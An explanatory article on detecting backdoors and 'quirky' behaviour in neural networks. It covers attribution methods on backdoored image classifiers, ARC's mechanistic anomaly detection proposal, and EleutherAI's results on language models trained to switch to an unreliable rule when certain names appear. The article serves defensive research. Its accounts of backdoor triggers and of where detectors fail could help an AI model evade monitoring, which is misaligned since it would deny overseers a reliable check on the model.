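With so few images, anything between 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing. All four attribution methods did well on seven of the 14 networks (the six with backdoors and the one trained on blurred faces), so Denain and Steinhardt are too harsh in concluding that these methods were close to random for most of the anomalies. Their conclusion does fit most of the results for missing classes and Grad-CAM's results for printed numbers. Most of the near-random results in the study came from a fifth method, which generates images to show what a layer responds to.

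The failures are still serious. Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions, barely separated images with a printed number from images without one, even though the number was visible and in a fixed place. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers had normal networks for comparison and already knew which images were abnormal. Half the backdoored networks had the trigger in 30% to 50% of their training data, which makes a backdoor easier to find. Because of these advantages, success on this test is weaker evidence than failure.

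### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of detecting when a network produces an output for an unusual reason. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group. In the main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show, and a diamond appears on camera. Normally the diamond appears because it is still in the vault, but a thief could produce the same picture by tampering with the camera.

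The method starts from trusted examples in which the output is known to arise in the normal way, and from an explanation of how the network produces it. For a new input $x^*$ and an output $f$, it asks how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

the normal explanation accounts for. If something else produces the difference, the detector raises an alarm. ARC stresses that a network can process a strange input normally, or an ordinary input abnormally. The image at $(3, 0)$ would be a strange input that the network processes normally, provided that its background doesn't influence the label.

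Nobody had a satisfactory definition of "explanation" when Christiano proposed this, and ARC's research programme included finding one. ARC suggested backdoors as a first test because a network with a backdoor has two clearly different mechanisms, and researchers know which one is active.

#### EleutherAI's tests on language models

At EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler versions of the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two language models so that each answered as accurately as it could if a question mentioned a name from one group, such as Alice, but used a fixed but unreliable rule if the question mentioned a name from another group, such as Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on harder questions with new names.

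The baseline detectors scored the models' activations (their internal values) with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how densely training points surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. The more mechanistic detectors used attributions, estimates of how much the answer would change if one component's output were replaced by its average. A variant called probe shift measured how similar replacements affected a small classifier trained to predict the model's answers. The table gives average AUROCs.

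| What the detector uses | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 84.6% | 65.2% |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 85.2% | 73.7% |

On Mistral, the best mechanistic detector beat the best activation baseline by 0.6 percentage points. On Llama, it was 2.5 points behind and didn't beat the plain Mahalanobis distance either.

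Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In an earlier report on Mistral, EleutherAI found that attributions with the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 92.5% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 56.8% for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. On questions about the population of cities, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 100% compared with 90.9% for attributions. The attributions evidently contain some different information, but Johnston and colleagues got no improvement from combining them with activations.

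The detectors may also have responded partly to the names. When the questions used only "Alice" and "Bob", a detector could succeed by identifying which name was present, and adding more names made most tasks harder. A detector that relied on the names would only be detecting unusual inputs, and mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do more than that.

EleutherAI later tried more elaborate representations of Llama's activations, using sparse autoencoders and normalising flows, and got results close to those of the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Detection worked poorly on Llama partly because its two ways of answering were less distinct than Mistral's, but detection also failed on some tasks where they were clearly different. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

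#### From language models to image classifiers

These experiments show that estimating the effects of a network's components isn't enough on its own to consistently beat a simple distance measure. They don't show that mechanistic methods would fail on image classifiers, because they used two language models and simple triggers. They also didn't test ARC's full proposal, because none of the detectors had an explanation of the normal behaviour in ARC's sense.

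EleutherAI also ran one exploratory experiment on images. The Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 80% for an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance for a classifier trained to resist attacks. An attribution method did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier. Adversarial images are unusual inputs, and networks also process them unusually, so the experiment can't show which of the two a method detects.

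A cleaner test would use correctly labelled photographs of ducks, some of which the classifier recognises by the beak and others by the water. The choice of trusted examples would be critical. If the classifier relied on water in the trusted photographs too, water would be part of its normal mechanism, and a detector working as intended would not flag the error when the classifier labelled an empty lake "waterbird".
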